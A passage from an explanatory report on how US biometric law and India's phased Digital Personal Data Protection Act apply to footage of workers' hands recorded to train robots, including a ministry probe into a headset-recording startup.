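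It isn't clear whether the act covers hand tracking for robots. The act excludes ordinary photographs, so it probably doesn't cover video alone. Using software to locate 21 points on a worker's hand is closer to a scan of hand geometry, which the act does cover. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that face measurements fell outside the act if they couldn't identify anyone, and a robot company could argue that its hand data describes only movement.

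India, where much of the recording takes place, has a privacy law that is only partly in force. Mondaq's *Corporate investigations and Indian data privacy law* explains that some provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act took effect in November 2025 and that the government scheduled the rest for November 2026 and May 2027. The main rules on consent take effect in May 2027. Until then, according to the law firm CMS, people take certain complaints to government-appointed officers under an older information technology law. That law's rules on sensitive data cover hand measurements only when they are used to verify someone's identity, so they offer little protection to workers whose hands are recorded to train robots.

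According to a machine-written summary in OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026), India's IT ministry opened an investigation in May into the consent and privacy practices of Human Archive, a startup that puts camera headsets on Indian gig workers. Rai reports that Pronto's recordings had also drawn the ministry's attention.

From May 2027, the new act will require consent that is free, specific, informed and unconditional. Companies will be able to keep using data from people who agreed earlier, as long as they send those people a proper notice and stop if consent is withdrawn. The act also lets employers process some data without consent for employment purposes, and it has an exemption for research. Selling footage of a worker to a robot company is hard to describe as an employment purpose, but companies may well try to use the research exemption.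 Kirubakaran never consented, so whoever holds the footage will need a legal reason of this kind to keep using it.
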